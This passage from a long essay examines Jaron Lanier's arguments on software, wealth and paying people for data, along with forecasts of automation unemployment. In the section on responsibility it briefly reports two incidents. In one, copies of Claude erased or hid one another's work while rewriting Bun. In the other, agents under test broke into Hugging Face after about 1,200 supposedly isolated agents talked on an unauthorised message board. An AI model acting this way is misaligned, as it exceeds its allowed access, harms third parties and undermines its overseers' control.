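Lanier's own fear was that the gap between the richest people and everyone else might widen, even if everyone became richer. He thought computers were making capitalism more efficient, so people could build fortunes in months instead of decades and had the rest of their lives to add to them. If one family's wealth doubles every five years and another's every 20, the first will have grown 256-fold after 40 years and the second fourfold.

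Lanier wrote that the rich still had the same kind of body as everyone else, but that biotechnology might change that. The rich could buy better genes for their children or come close to immortality, and by 2050 they might seem almost a different species. He expected such treatments to be expensive because biotechnology would depend on software, and software would remain bad. As a result, only the rich would live for centuries. Bad software would also make it hard for a lone killer to design the plague Joy feared, so Lanier considered it humanity's "best insurance" for survival.

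Lanier predicted that if hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years and software did not, the job of looking after computers would occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". This was nearly the reverse of Wiener's forecast. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier recalled that Time magazine had predicted in 1966 that no American would need to work for a living by 2000. He suggested that the labour of keeping computers running might be one reason people still did.

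Lanier's helpdesk prediction has failed. Computer occupations employ only a few percent of American workers, and AI programs now answer many of the questions that helpdesk staff once did. His fear about wealth has proved more accurate. The largest fortunes have grown much faster than ordinary incomes since 2000, although the rich still cannot buy anything close to immortality.

### Kurzweil's reply and the Edge discussion

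Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties of one's current job. His example was the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, so a plan to finish in 15 years seemed absurd to them, because at that rate the work would take 10,000 years. But if output doubled every year, the total after *n* years would be 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths, enough to complete the genome in the fourteenth year. Scientists announced a working draft in 2000.

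Lanier had anticipated this kind of argument in his postscript. He wrote that dinosaurs grew larger and larger in a contest over size, and that a dinosaur who trusted the trend would have expected its descendants to touch the moon. Kurzweil answered that greater size is only sometimes an advantage, while cheaper computing always is. This explains why people will keep trying to make computing cheaper, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed. He had a better reply in the history of computing machines, since engineers had gone through five technologies in a century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, moving to the next whenever one approached its limits.

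Kurzweil denied that complex software must break down, and cited the programs that land aircraft. He also compared speech-recognition products. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the computing power a dollar could buy.

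With these estimates, Kurzweil concedes much of Lanier's case. Over 30 years, software productivity would grow by a factor of 32 (2⁵) and hardware by a factor of about a billion (2³⁰). If progress depended on programmers alone, software would fall far behind hardware, as Lanier said. But Kurzweil expected programs to organise themselves. Neural networks and similar methods could produce behaviour that their designers had not planned, without the brittleness of rules written line by line. He argued that nature had done something similar. By his estimate, the genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections because the brain adjusts its own wiring as a person grows up.

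Kurzweil dismissed the fear about the rich, arguing that information technologies quickly become almost free. This has been true of web searches and telephone calls, but much less true of medicine. A gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023 has a list price of $2.2 million.

Some of the other replies appear in McCarty (2000), *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. The historian George Dyson replied that bad code was bringing the digital world to life, because errors and leftovers were driving programmers towards the fault-tolerant methods that had succeeded in biology. But errors lead to improvement only if something keeps the useful ones and discards the rest, and most crashes do not improve a program. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), the programmer Eric Raymond also disagreed with Lanier, but he denied that life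 is especially robust. A single mutation in certain genes of a fruit fly can drastically alter its body.

Dennett asked whether Lanier meant that the totalists' dream was impossible or that it was dangerous because they might succeed. He thought the most coherent reading was in between, that the totalists were wrong but anyone who took them seriously might build something else that was evil. This is a fair account of the essay, and it shows that Lanier's reassurance to Joy depends on the totalists' dream being impossible.

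### The software argument in 2026

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and one project from May 2026 tests nearly every point of Lanier's argument. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

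Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, tried it on three files, and then had the model translate all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies reviewed every change, seeing only the new code and under instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, when it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The computing would have cost a customer about $165,000. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

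Large rewrites used to go much worse. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a team that expects to need nine months can take more than two years, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version. The new Bun was also in practical use. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it already ran on an unreleased version of Bun, which supported Sumner's statement that the tool had switched to the Rust port.

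This refutes Lanier's forecast that computers would not become skilled engineers if the previous 50 years of software were any guide. It also greatly weakens his claim about old code, that programmers could rarely escape early choices. Sumner writes that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for a project like his. Lanier's point about lazy judges can't explain the result either, because the tests existed before Claude started and Sumner deleted and skipped none of them.

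The argument about layers still partly holds. Claude rewrote Bun, a program that Claude Code runs on, which is close to the neural network that rewrites its own operating system. But so much could change quickly because Sumner kept Bun's design, features and tests, as well as the large C and C++ components underneath, including the engine that executes JavaScript. The project shows that AI can replace a slow layer when people can state exactly what the replacement must do, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly AI could design a new one.

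Software is also still brittle, in that a small error can make it fail outright. Bun's port from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the finished program because it looked like a check for use during testing, and a feature for web developers stopped working. A more serious failure came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Lanier had joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots. AI has made faults much easier to find and fix, however, and the new version of Bun also fixed 128 bugs that were in the old one.

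Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods would avoid much of this brittleness. A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can follow a misspelled instruction that would have stopped an older program, although it may also present a wrong answer as certain. Kurzweil expected progress to come largely from copying the brain region by region, but developers mostly trained general networks on more data with more computing power. This weakened Lanier's case against the fifth belief, because faster hardware did improve the quality of software once programmers had methods that could use it. Lanier had allowed an exception for "unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the new training methods probably qualify.

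Lanier argued that people need not share Joy's fears of autonomous machines and cheap engineered plagues because software would remain bad. Software has since improved, so anyone who still wants to dismiss those fears needs another reason.

### Responsibility for what machines do

Lanier held that people would be responsible for whatever happened, regardless of the quality of software, because it would be the work of "individual people who do specific things". He wrote that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who believe machines decide will stop deciding themselves. He rejected technological determinism and thought Kurzweil and Joy had both given in to it.

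Sumner's account fits this well. About two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began using commands that hid or erased one another's work, and Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. He watched the output for most of the 11 days and made the final decision himself. A manager who said that "the AI rewrote Bun" would leave out the person who chose the goal and the tests and decided when to release it.

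An incident in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with Lanier's view. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames OpenAI, comparing it to someone who puts experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hopes that one will get through without a crash. Lanier would presumably agree. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

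Lanier's essay conflates two claims, that people are to blame for what their machines do and that people will remain in control of those machines. The first can be true even if the second is false. Someone who carelessly releases a virus is responsible for the epidemic but cannot stop it. Similarly, OpenAI can be fully responsible for the break-in even though nobody there planned it.

Since 2023 Lanier, who has worked at Microsoft since 2006, has applied the same position to language models. "There Is No A.I.", his essay in the New Yorker that April, set out this view, and he explained it the next month in an interview with Florence Read for UnHerd. He described a model such as GPT as a "giant mash-up of human expression", and thought people should see it as a form of collaboration among everyone whose work went into it. He said we might "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code",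 but only if we believed too much in the software's intelligence. He had refused to sign that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it treated the technology as an alien being, which he saw no way to regulate.

Lanier told Read that the mystical view of AI "lets them off the hook", meaning the people who build and regulate it. He compared AI to the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. He thought the software was probably useful and that the harm came from how Boeing sold it, withheld information about it and trained pilots. This understates the software's flaws, since it could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. But Boeing's engineers chose that design, so the case still supports his point that people are to blame.

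Lanier has kept to this view as the models have improved. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that Lanier recently compared a language model to a version of Wikipedia whose contributors are less visible and mostly did not volunteer. He said that anyone who opened what people call the black box of a model would find only people, in the form of the data they had made.

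The description is accurate about where the models' material comes from, but it explains less and less of what they can do. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and models have proved theorems that no human had proved, so those proofs can't be traced back to a person who wrote them down. Lanier told Read in 2023 that the models contained "no actual representation" of ideas, which is hard to reconcile with original mathematics.

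Lanier says that nobody can prove or disprove that a machine has an inner life, and he offers his view mainly as a useful way to think. It should therefore be judged by whether it makes people more careful. It should help where the danger is misplaced trust, as when a company sells a chatbot as a wise companion. But it could do harm if a capable system acts in ways its makers did not foresee, because people tend to take fewer precautions with something they regard as a tool.

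In a talk at Berkeley, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, Lanier (2023) proposed that developers calculate how much each person's data influenced a given result from an AI model. The calculation would help explain the model's behaviour and show whom to pay. He had been developing the idea of such payments for a decade.

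## Jaron Lanier on unpaid data and the middle class, 2013

Lanier set out his scheme for such payments in *Who Owns the Future?* (May 2013). In his 2000 essay, he had feared that computers would widen the gap between the richest people and everyone else. He now thought he could explain how, and he shared some of the blame because he had been an early supporter of the idea that information should be free. In *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (Been, 2013), he said he had expected free information to produce better and more open journalism. Anyone could now publish, but the money and power had gone to "the people with the biggest computers".

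### From free data to lost wages

Lanier called these computers siren servers, after the singers in Greek myth who lured sailors to their deaths. Many consist of machines that fill a remote building and run as one, and all of them use unpaid data to make money for their owners. Lanier did not think the owners were usually malicious. He thought sudden power had seduced them and they did not realise they were hurting other people.

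The data come from ordinary activities such as posting photographs, searching, shopping and correcting a bad translation. In *Share the Digital Wealth* (Dyson and Lanier), an extract from the book, Lanier complained that investors would value a company at tens of billions of dollars for its data about people, yet could not imagine that those people had anything valuable to offer.

The owner uses the data to gain an advantage over everyone who sees only a small part of the market. Lanier told Been that Amazon tracks prices everywhere, even in small independent shops, so that nobody can undersell it. Google helps advertisers predict which of the options a person sees is most likely to sway them. A finance company can bundle investments so that somebody else holds the risk.

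Insurance is the clearest case of shifting risk. Suppose 90 people each have medical bills of $1,000 a year and ten people each have bills of $11,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $2,000. An insurer with enough data can cover only the healthy 90, charge them $1,500 each and make $45,000. The other ten still have $110,000 in bills between them. In an interview reproduced by the online shop Desertcart, Lanier said that the risk a siren server avoids does not disappear, and that everyone else has to pay for it. He was right, but paying those ten people a few dollars for their data would hardly help with bills of $11,000 each. Regulation works better. Since 2014, American law has stopped most health insurers from turning people away or charging them more because they are ill.

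Lanier's argument ends with the loss of paid work. In Salon's *Jaron Lanier*, he described a shift from a formal economy, where people receive wages and pensions, to an informal one, where they receive reputation and favours. A touring musician with online fans may find a couch to sleep on, but favours do not support anyone through illness or old age, or pay for raising children. Lanier thought a middle class had always needed some artificial protection, such as pensions, academic tenure or a limited number of taxi licences. Musicians, photographers and journalists had lost theirs first, and he expected doctors and lawyers to follow. He argued that this would endanger democracy, because democracy depends on ordinary people together being able to outspend the rich.

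Lanier had some evidence for the creative trades. He looked for American musicians who made a living by promoting themselves online, and found about 50 in hip-hop and a few hundred altogether. Job losses at newspapers are better documented. The Pew Research Center found that American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. Lanier blamed much of newspapers' trouble on Craigslist, a website that took over their classified advertisements, but he also praised it for not spying on its users. Craigslist harmed newspapers by offering a cheaper service, so paying its users for their data would not have saved reporters' jobs.

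He also predicted that siren servers would eventually destroy their own income. Toymakers buy advertisements on Google, for example, but once people could print toys at home from free files, no toymakers would be left to advertise. Lanier expected this to happen in one industry after another. It has not happened so far. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported advertising sales of $196 billion for 2025.

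### Kodak and Instagram

Lanier's best-known example compares two photography companies. At its height, Kodak employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion. By 2012 it was bankrupt, and Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for $1 billion. Kodak had been worth about $200,000 per employee, and Instagram was worth about $77 million per employee. Lanier's explanation for the missing jobs was that millions of people still did the work that made Instagram valuable, by posting pictures and keeping up their connections, but only 13 of them were paid for it.

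Most of Kodak's jobs had gone before Instagram existed, so Instagram cannot have destroyed them. Kodak had only about 20,000 employees left when the app launched in October 2010. In Princeton CITP's *Who Owns the Future?*, the sociologist Gina Neff pointed out that layoffs at Kodak and IBM began before there was a commercial web. She said she had not finished Lanier's book, and one reader replied that computer networks and information-based office work were much older than the web. Some of Kodak's jobs also continued elsewhere, since its chemicals division, with more than 17,000 employees, became an independent firm in 1994.

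Other critics blamed politicians and managers. emptywheel's *The Internet Didn’t Kill the Middle Class; Laxity and Apathy Did* attributed the loss of American factory jobs mainly to trade agreements such as NAFTA, and criticised Kodak for not building its own Instagram. A reader replied that Kodak had anticipated digital photography but had invested in digital cameras, a very competitive business that camera phones then ruined. On this account, technology did eliminate Kodak's jobs, but through camera phones rather than social networks.

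The two companies also did different work. Kodak made film, cameras and chemicals, while Instagram relied on phones that other companies made. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had more than a million workers in 2012. Many camera-making jobs had therefore moved to Asia, where they did not benefit Kodak's home city of Rochester, New York.

Techdirt's *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous* objected that Lanier had left out the people who earn money through platforms. eBay counted 724,000 Americans who made a primary or secondary income from selling on the site, and another 1.5 million who supplemented their income that way. Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for creative projects in advance, had raised $535 million for about 44,000 projects in four years.

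These figures show that many people earn something, but not that they earn a living. The Kickstarter money averages about $12,000 per project, paid once, and has to cover the project's costs. eBay's count combines full-time traders with people who have another job. Techdirt made a stronger argument by quoting the economist Donald Boudreaux, who rewrote Lanier's passage about farming. Agriculture once employed 90 percent of Americans and now employs about 1 percent, yet the rest found other work. One company's shrinking payroll is weak evidence about employment as a whole, and the number of Americans in work kept rising after 2013.

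Lanier's comparison does show how few employees a very large network needs. According to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), Meta had 66,775 employees in September 2026, 15 percent fewer than a year earlier and less than half of Kodak's peak workforce. About 3.64 billion people used its apps every day.

### Two-way links and small payments

Lanier's remedy builds on an idea from the 1960s, when the computing pioneer Ted Nelson imagined a network in which every link would work in both directions. Owners would always know who was using their material, whereas on today's web a page can link to another without the second page's owner knowing. Lanier wanted to attach a small payment to each use.

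Lanier gave the example of a translator. An automatic translation program learns from human translations, so the program would record whose phrases it had used. If it drew on one translator's phrases 5,000 times a day and each use paid a hundredth of a cent, she would receive 50 cents a day, or about $180 a year. The payments would continue after she stopped working. Lanier hoped that people would build up many small royalties over a lifetime, so that freelance work would bring them wealth as well as income. Graeff notes in *Who Owns the Future? book review* that the scheme covered clicks and other traces of online activity as well as deliberate creations. Lanier even thought that the government should owe money to a passer-by recognised by one of its cameras.

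People would pay each other directly, without a central company. But if the middle class mostly pays itself, it gets no richer unless the economy grows or the owners of siren servers give up some of their profit. Lanier expected both. He believed that the economy would grow if people could sell information, and that companies which merely stood between users would go out of business.

He also believed the money would spread widely, because people's interest in one another on social networks is spread widely. Music streaming gives reason to doubt this. Spotify pays according to how often people play each song, which is about as close as any large business has come to Lanier's system. It paid out about $10 billion in 2024, but a small minority of musicians received most of it, and most people who have uploaded a song earn almost nothing. Lanier blamed central hubs for such results. Listeners'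 tendency to choose songs that are already popular is probably a bigger cause, and two-way links would not change that.

Techdirt objected that a price on every piece of information would work like a tollbooth, so people would share less. It also argued that users are already paid in free storage, software and communication. Research by Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues supports this second point. When they offered Americans money to give up Facebook for a month, a typical user wanted roughly $40 to $50. But users cannot pay rent with these services, and the benefit does not grow when they contribute more or better data.

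### Morozov's criticism

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2013) reviewed the book for the Washington Post and found it "eccentric but unconvincing". He objected first to the record-keeping, since paying everyone for everything would require watching everyone all the time. Lanier thought privacy was largely lost already and that commercial rights would protect people better than new civil rights would. Companies already collect much of the data, but they can delete it or separate it from people's names. Lanier's system would have to keep the names attached permanently so that the right people could be paid.

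Morozov also asked why Amazon should pay customers for what it learns from their purchases, when nobody expects a cheque from a supermarket for choosing one brand of milk over another. Many supermarkets do pay for this information, through loyalty cards that give shoppers discounts in exchange for a record of what they buy. The discounts are often only around 1 percent of spending, which suggests that nobody could live on payments for such data. Morozov was also appalled by the idea of putting a price on every decision, which he thought would turn people into constant salesmen of their own lives.

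Lanier also responded to two more of Morozov's objections, which Been put to him. One was that a taxi driver who loses his job to a self-driving car has no claim to royalties unless he helped to make its maps. Lanier replied that streets change, so the maps always need new data. A cyclist might be the first to notice a pothole, he said, and that report would be worth more because few people could supply it. He accepted that taxi drivers would have to find other work. His reply is weaker now, because driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities and use their own sensors to detect changes in the road. Even if cyclists were paid for reporting potholes, the money would not go to the drivers who lost their jobs.

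The other objection was that Wikipedia's volunteers might lose their motivation if money were involved. Lanier answered that readers and writers would pay one another, rather than being paid by Wikipedia. This does not answer the objection, because a volunteer who earns more from articles about celebrities than from articles about chemistry has a reason to write about celebrities, no matter who pays.

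Publishers Weekly's review of *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) called Lanier's diagnosis brilliant and his remedy unconvincing. His next version of the remedy relied less on links and more on bargaining.

### Data as labour

In 2018 Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors proposed treating data as labour, which means paying people for the data they produce. Their paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, contrasts this with the present system, in which companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. Under that system, people who lose their jobs to AI would have to live on a basic income or find work that AI cannot do. Lanier and his co-authors hoped that many of them could instead earn money and self-respect by supplying AI with good data.

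They explained the lack of payment partly by history, since users had grown accustomed to free services, and partly by monopsony, a market in which one buyer is so dominant that it can set the price. The usual measure of a buyer's power is the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which supply rises when pay rises by 1 percent. A monopsonist that maximises profit pays

pay = value of the last unit supplied × ε ÷ (1 + ε).

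If ε is 0.5, the buyer pays a third of what the work is worth to it. With many competing buyers, ε is very large for each, and pay comes close to the full value. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment that varied pay at random on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and measured elasticities well below one. They estimated even lower elasticities for a programme in which Microsoft gives people points for using its search engine, Bing.

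These low elasticities support their claim that large platforms could underpay people, but weaken their claim that paying for data would make AI more productive. If people hardly search more when the reward goes up, higher pay will mostly move money from companies to users without producing much new data. Payment might still improve quality where the work takes skill, such as correcting a translation, but for everyday searches and clicks the main reason to pay is fairness.

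Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues considered three ways to counter the platforms' power. Competitors could offer users a better deal, governments could give people more rights over their data, and users could form a "data labor union" that would control access to their data and go on strike. A shorter article by Lanier and Weyl, *Should we treat data as labor?*, also raised the possibility of a minimum data wage. Both men worked for Microsoft, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers, since it was behind Google and Facebook in collecting data.

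Comparing Facebook's users to workers makes more sense as a description of bargaining than of what users do, since many people will find it odd to call scrolling through photographs "labour". A factory can easily do without any one of its workers but cannot run if they all leave, which is why workers formed unions. Facebook is in the same position with its users.

### Dividing a platform's profit among its users

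Meta's accounts give a rough idea of how much money is at stake. It made a profit of $60.46 billion in 2025 and had 3.58 billion daily users that December:

$60.46 billion ÷ 3.58 billion = $16.89 per user per year.

Without a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion that year, the share would have been about $21. Even Meta's entire revenue of $201 billion, before expenses, comes to only $56 per user.

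An equal division hides large differences between users, since advertisers pay several times more to reach an American than to reach the average user. But the amounts are far too small to replace a wage. Someone who wanted $40,000 a year from equal shares of profit would need nearly 2,400 companies like Meta. The shares would be large only if the same profit were divided among Meta's employees, at about $767,000 for each of the 78,865 it had at the end of 2025.

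Lanier could answer that he was writing about a future economy in which automation has turned most industries into information businesses, so there would be much more money to share. The 2018 paper makes a similar assumption in suggesting that data work could become a significant part of national income. For now, though, payments for everyday data would be a small bonus for people in rich countries. They would matter more to people in poor countries, where $17 can be several days' pay.

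### What one person's data is worth

Dividing profit equally avoids the harder question of how much each person's data contributed. Economists usually value a contribution by its marginal effect, or how much the total would fall without it. This method gives a strange result for data.

Suppose a company predicts what customers want by averaging data from *n* people, and the service is worth $1 million × (1 − 1/*n*). Data from one person is worth nothing, and each additional person improves the average's reliability by less than the one before. With 1,000 people, the service is worth $999,000, and if one person leaves, its value falls by about $1. If the company paid everyone their marginal value, it would pay out about $1,000 in total and keep the remaining $998,000, even though it would have nothing to sell without the data.

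Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues accept that extra data eventually improves any fixed estimate very little. They argue that larger collections also let AI do harder and more valuable tasks, so the value of data as a whole may fall slowly or even rise. The success of language models since then suggests they were right. But a model trained on trillions of words would be almost exactly as good without one person's posts.

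One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(Pᵢ with *i*) − *v*(Pᵢ)]

Here φᵢ is contributor *i*'s share, *v* is the value a group can produce, Pᵢ is the group that joined before *i*, and the sum covers all *n*! orders of joining.

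Suppose Ana and Ben each give a translation program the same medical phrases, and Carla gives it legal ones. The program is worth $60 with only the medical phrases, $30 with only the legal ones, and $120 with both.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | $0 | $60 | $60 |
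| Ben, Carla, Ana | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | $90 | $0 | $30 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$35** | **$35** | **$50** |

Ana and Ben would receive nothing by the marginal measure, because the program would lose no value if only one of them left. But if both left, it would lose $90. The Shapley value gives them $35 each, and the three shares add up to $120.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical, because twenty contributors can form more than a million groups and a developer would have to train and test a model for each one. In 2019 the Stanford researchers Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou showed how to estimate the values from a sample of orders, but even this takes a great deal of computation for a large model. The 2018 paper suggested a method that needs less computation, which estimates how a single piece of data changes a model's predictions without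 retraining the model.

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. In the example with 1,000 people, each person's Shapley share is $999 if only they count. If the company is counted as one more contributor, it receives about $991,500 and each person about $7.50, because it can do without any one of them but their data are useless without its computers. If the 1,000 people act as a single union, the union and the company are the only contributors and each is useless without the other, so the union receives half of the total, or about $500 per person. By this calculation, people would receive more for the same data through Lanier and Weyl's union than through payments each negotiates alone.

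### Payments for AI training data

AI companies have begun to pay for some of the material they train on. The largest known payment came from a lawsuit by three writers against Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. A judge gave preliminary approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025, and another judge made it final in July 2026. AP (2026) reported that it covers more than 482,000 books, at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of them.

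According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026 and would cover about 70 percent of each award. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 per book. For a traditionally published book, the author normally splits this equally with the publisher, receiving about $1,100 now. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors consider the total small compensation for the continuing threat from AI companies.

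The settlement has little in common with Lanier's royalties. It pays once, and it pays the same for each book, however much the book shaped Claude's answers. It also compensates authors for piracy, not for training. The first judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal and that Anthropic had done wrong in how it obtained them. Under that ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book can train on it and owe the author nothing more. The case resembles the 2018 proposal in that the authors won by acting as a group, and few of them could have afforded to sue alone for $3,000.

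Licensing deals are closer to what Lanier wanted, because companies agree to them in advance and some pay every year. Most of the money goes to the businesses that hold the rights. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. The same year, Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Reddit kept the money, which came to about 82 cents a year for each of its about 73 million daily users. The publisher HarperCollins did offer writers a share, $2,500 for letting an AI company train on a book for three years.

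The "data jobs" that Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues predicted also exist. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and programmers, usually through contractors, to write and grade answers for training. These people receive an hourly fee and no royalties, so they earn the same amount however often a model uses what they taught it.

By late 2026, AI companies were paying people who owned copyrights or had rare skills. The ordinary users whose posts, searches and photographs Lanier wrote about in 2013 had neither, and still supplied their data in exchange for free services.

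## Forecasts that computers would take the jobs, 1964 to 2026

Lanier thought the middle class was losing ground because companies did not pay for data. Other writers feared technological unemployment, a lasting loss of work when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. Wiener had predicted it for the 1960s. Americans warned of it again in 1964, 2009 and 2011, each time when unemployment was high by the standards of the day.

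### The Triple Revolution memorandum, 1964

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were nuclear weapons, the civil rights movement, and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

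The committee argued that the economy distributes income mainly through jobs, while machines could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. People who lost their jobs to machines would have only enough money for necessities. They would buy less, so other workers would lose their jobs too, even though the factories could easily supply everyone. The committee believed that a permanent class of poor and jobless people was already forming.

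As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment was about 5.5 percent overall and about 30 percent among Black teenagers. The committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number.

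Its main remedy was for the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 extra teachers a year, building as many as a million low-cost homes a year, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. The committee estimated that the $2 billion would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, about 5 percent of the number it said were missing. It admitted that such programmes would probably not bring full employment.

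The committee disagreed with people who wanted to slow technological change, and asked for the "planned expansion of cybernation". But it also wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate how fast cybernation spread, which would be a form of restraint if officials could refuse a licence.

### The tax cut and the commission of 1966

Johnson was already trying a different approach when the committee wrote to him. He had asked Congress for a national commission on automation 13 days earlier, in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (Johnson, 1964). His government was also relying on an $11 billion tax cut, and he expected consumers and businesses to spend the money in ways that created jobs.

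The committee had doubted that demand could grow fast enough to reduce unemployment. It calculated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising, and by a further $40 billion to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Over three years, the total came to $130 billion to $150 billion. From 1963 to 1966, output grew by about $175 billion, or nearly $130 billion after inflation, and unemployment fell below 4 percent. The committee had estimated the necessary growth quite well but was wrong to doubt that demand could grow that fast. Spending on the Vietnam War added to demand from 1965.

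The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and Walter Reuther, the union leader whom Wiener had warned in 1949. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". They found that output per hour had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, up from about 2 percent in the decades before. They considered this a real acceleration but not a sharp break with the past, and they expected no such break in the next ten years.

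They reasoned that output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined. If each worker produces 3 percent more every year and the labour force grows by 1.5 percent, the economy has to grow by about 4.5 percent to keep everyone employed. If it grows by only 3 percent, unemployment rises by about 1.5 percentage points in a year. The government can correct this by cutting taxes or spending more, without restricting the machines.

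The commission did not think full employment would protect everyone. It wanted the government to provide 500,000 public-service jobs for people who could not find work, and asked Congress to consider a minimum income for families. This was close to what the Ad Hoc Committee had proposed, although the two groups disagreed about the cause of unemployment.

The committee had also expected productivity to grow even faster "from now on", but productivity growth fell by about half after 1973. For the next two decades, American economists worried that machines were raising output too slowly.

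### Martin Ford and the missing customers, 2009

In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Ford (2009) asked whether technology had made that year's economic crisis worse. He ran a software business and was surprised that economists hardly discussed what would happen if machines could do most people's jobs.

Ford asked readers to picture the world's consumers as lights moving through a tunnel, each as bright as that person's purchasing power. Businesses along the walls compete to attract them. He then supposed that machines take perhaps 40 or 50 percent of the jobs of "average" people, such as truck drivers, shop assistants and accounts clerks, and that those who lose their jobs cannot find other work. Their lights dim, and people who still have jobs become frightened and save, so businesses lose still more customers. Ford thought machines might be able to do many routine jobs within "a decade or two",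 which meant between 2019 and 2029. His worst case was 75 percent unemployment in the United States by 2089.

The Ad Hoc Committee had also said that jobless people buy less, but Ford centred his argument on the collapse of consumer demand. In an online comment, he wrote that the steel or electricity a machine uses is only a step towards a product that some person has to buy. If too few people can buy, he argued, the mass market collapses, and businesses stop investing because they no longer expect customers.

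But the money a company saves on wages goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit. Demand collapses only if those people hold on to the money and the government and central bank fail to make up the difference. This can go on for years, as it did in the 1930s. The owners might equally spend their profits on yachts and new factories, and then demand would hold up while much of the population was poor. Ford's argument is therefore a better reason to fear extreme inequality than to fear a shortage of customers.

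Kevin Carson objected, in a review on P2P Foundation's *Automation, Accelerating Technology and the Economy of the Future*, that Ford had ignored the "imploding price" of the machines. If tools become cheap enough, people without jobs can make more of what they need, such as clothes or furniture, though not land or hospital care.

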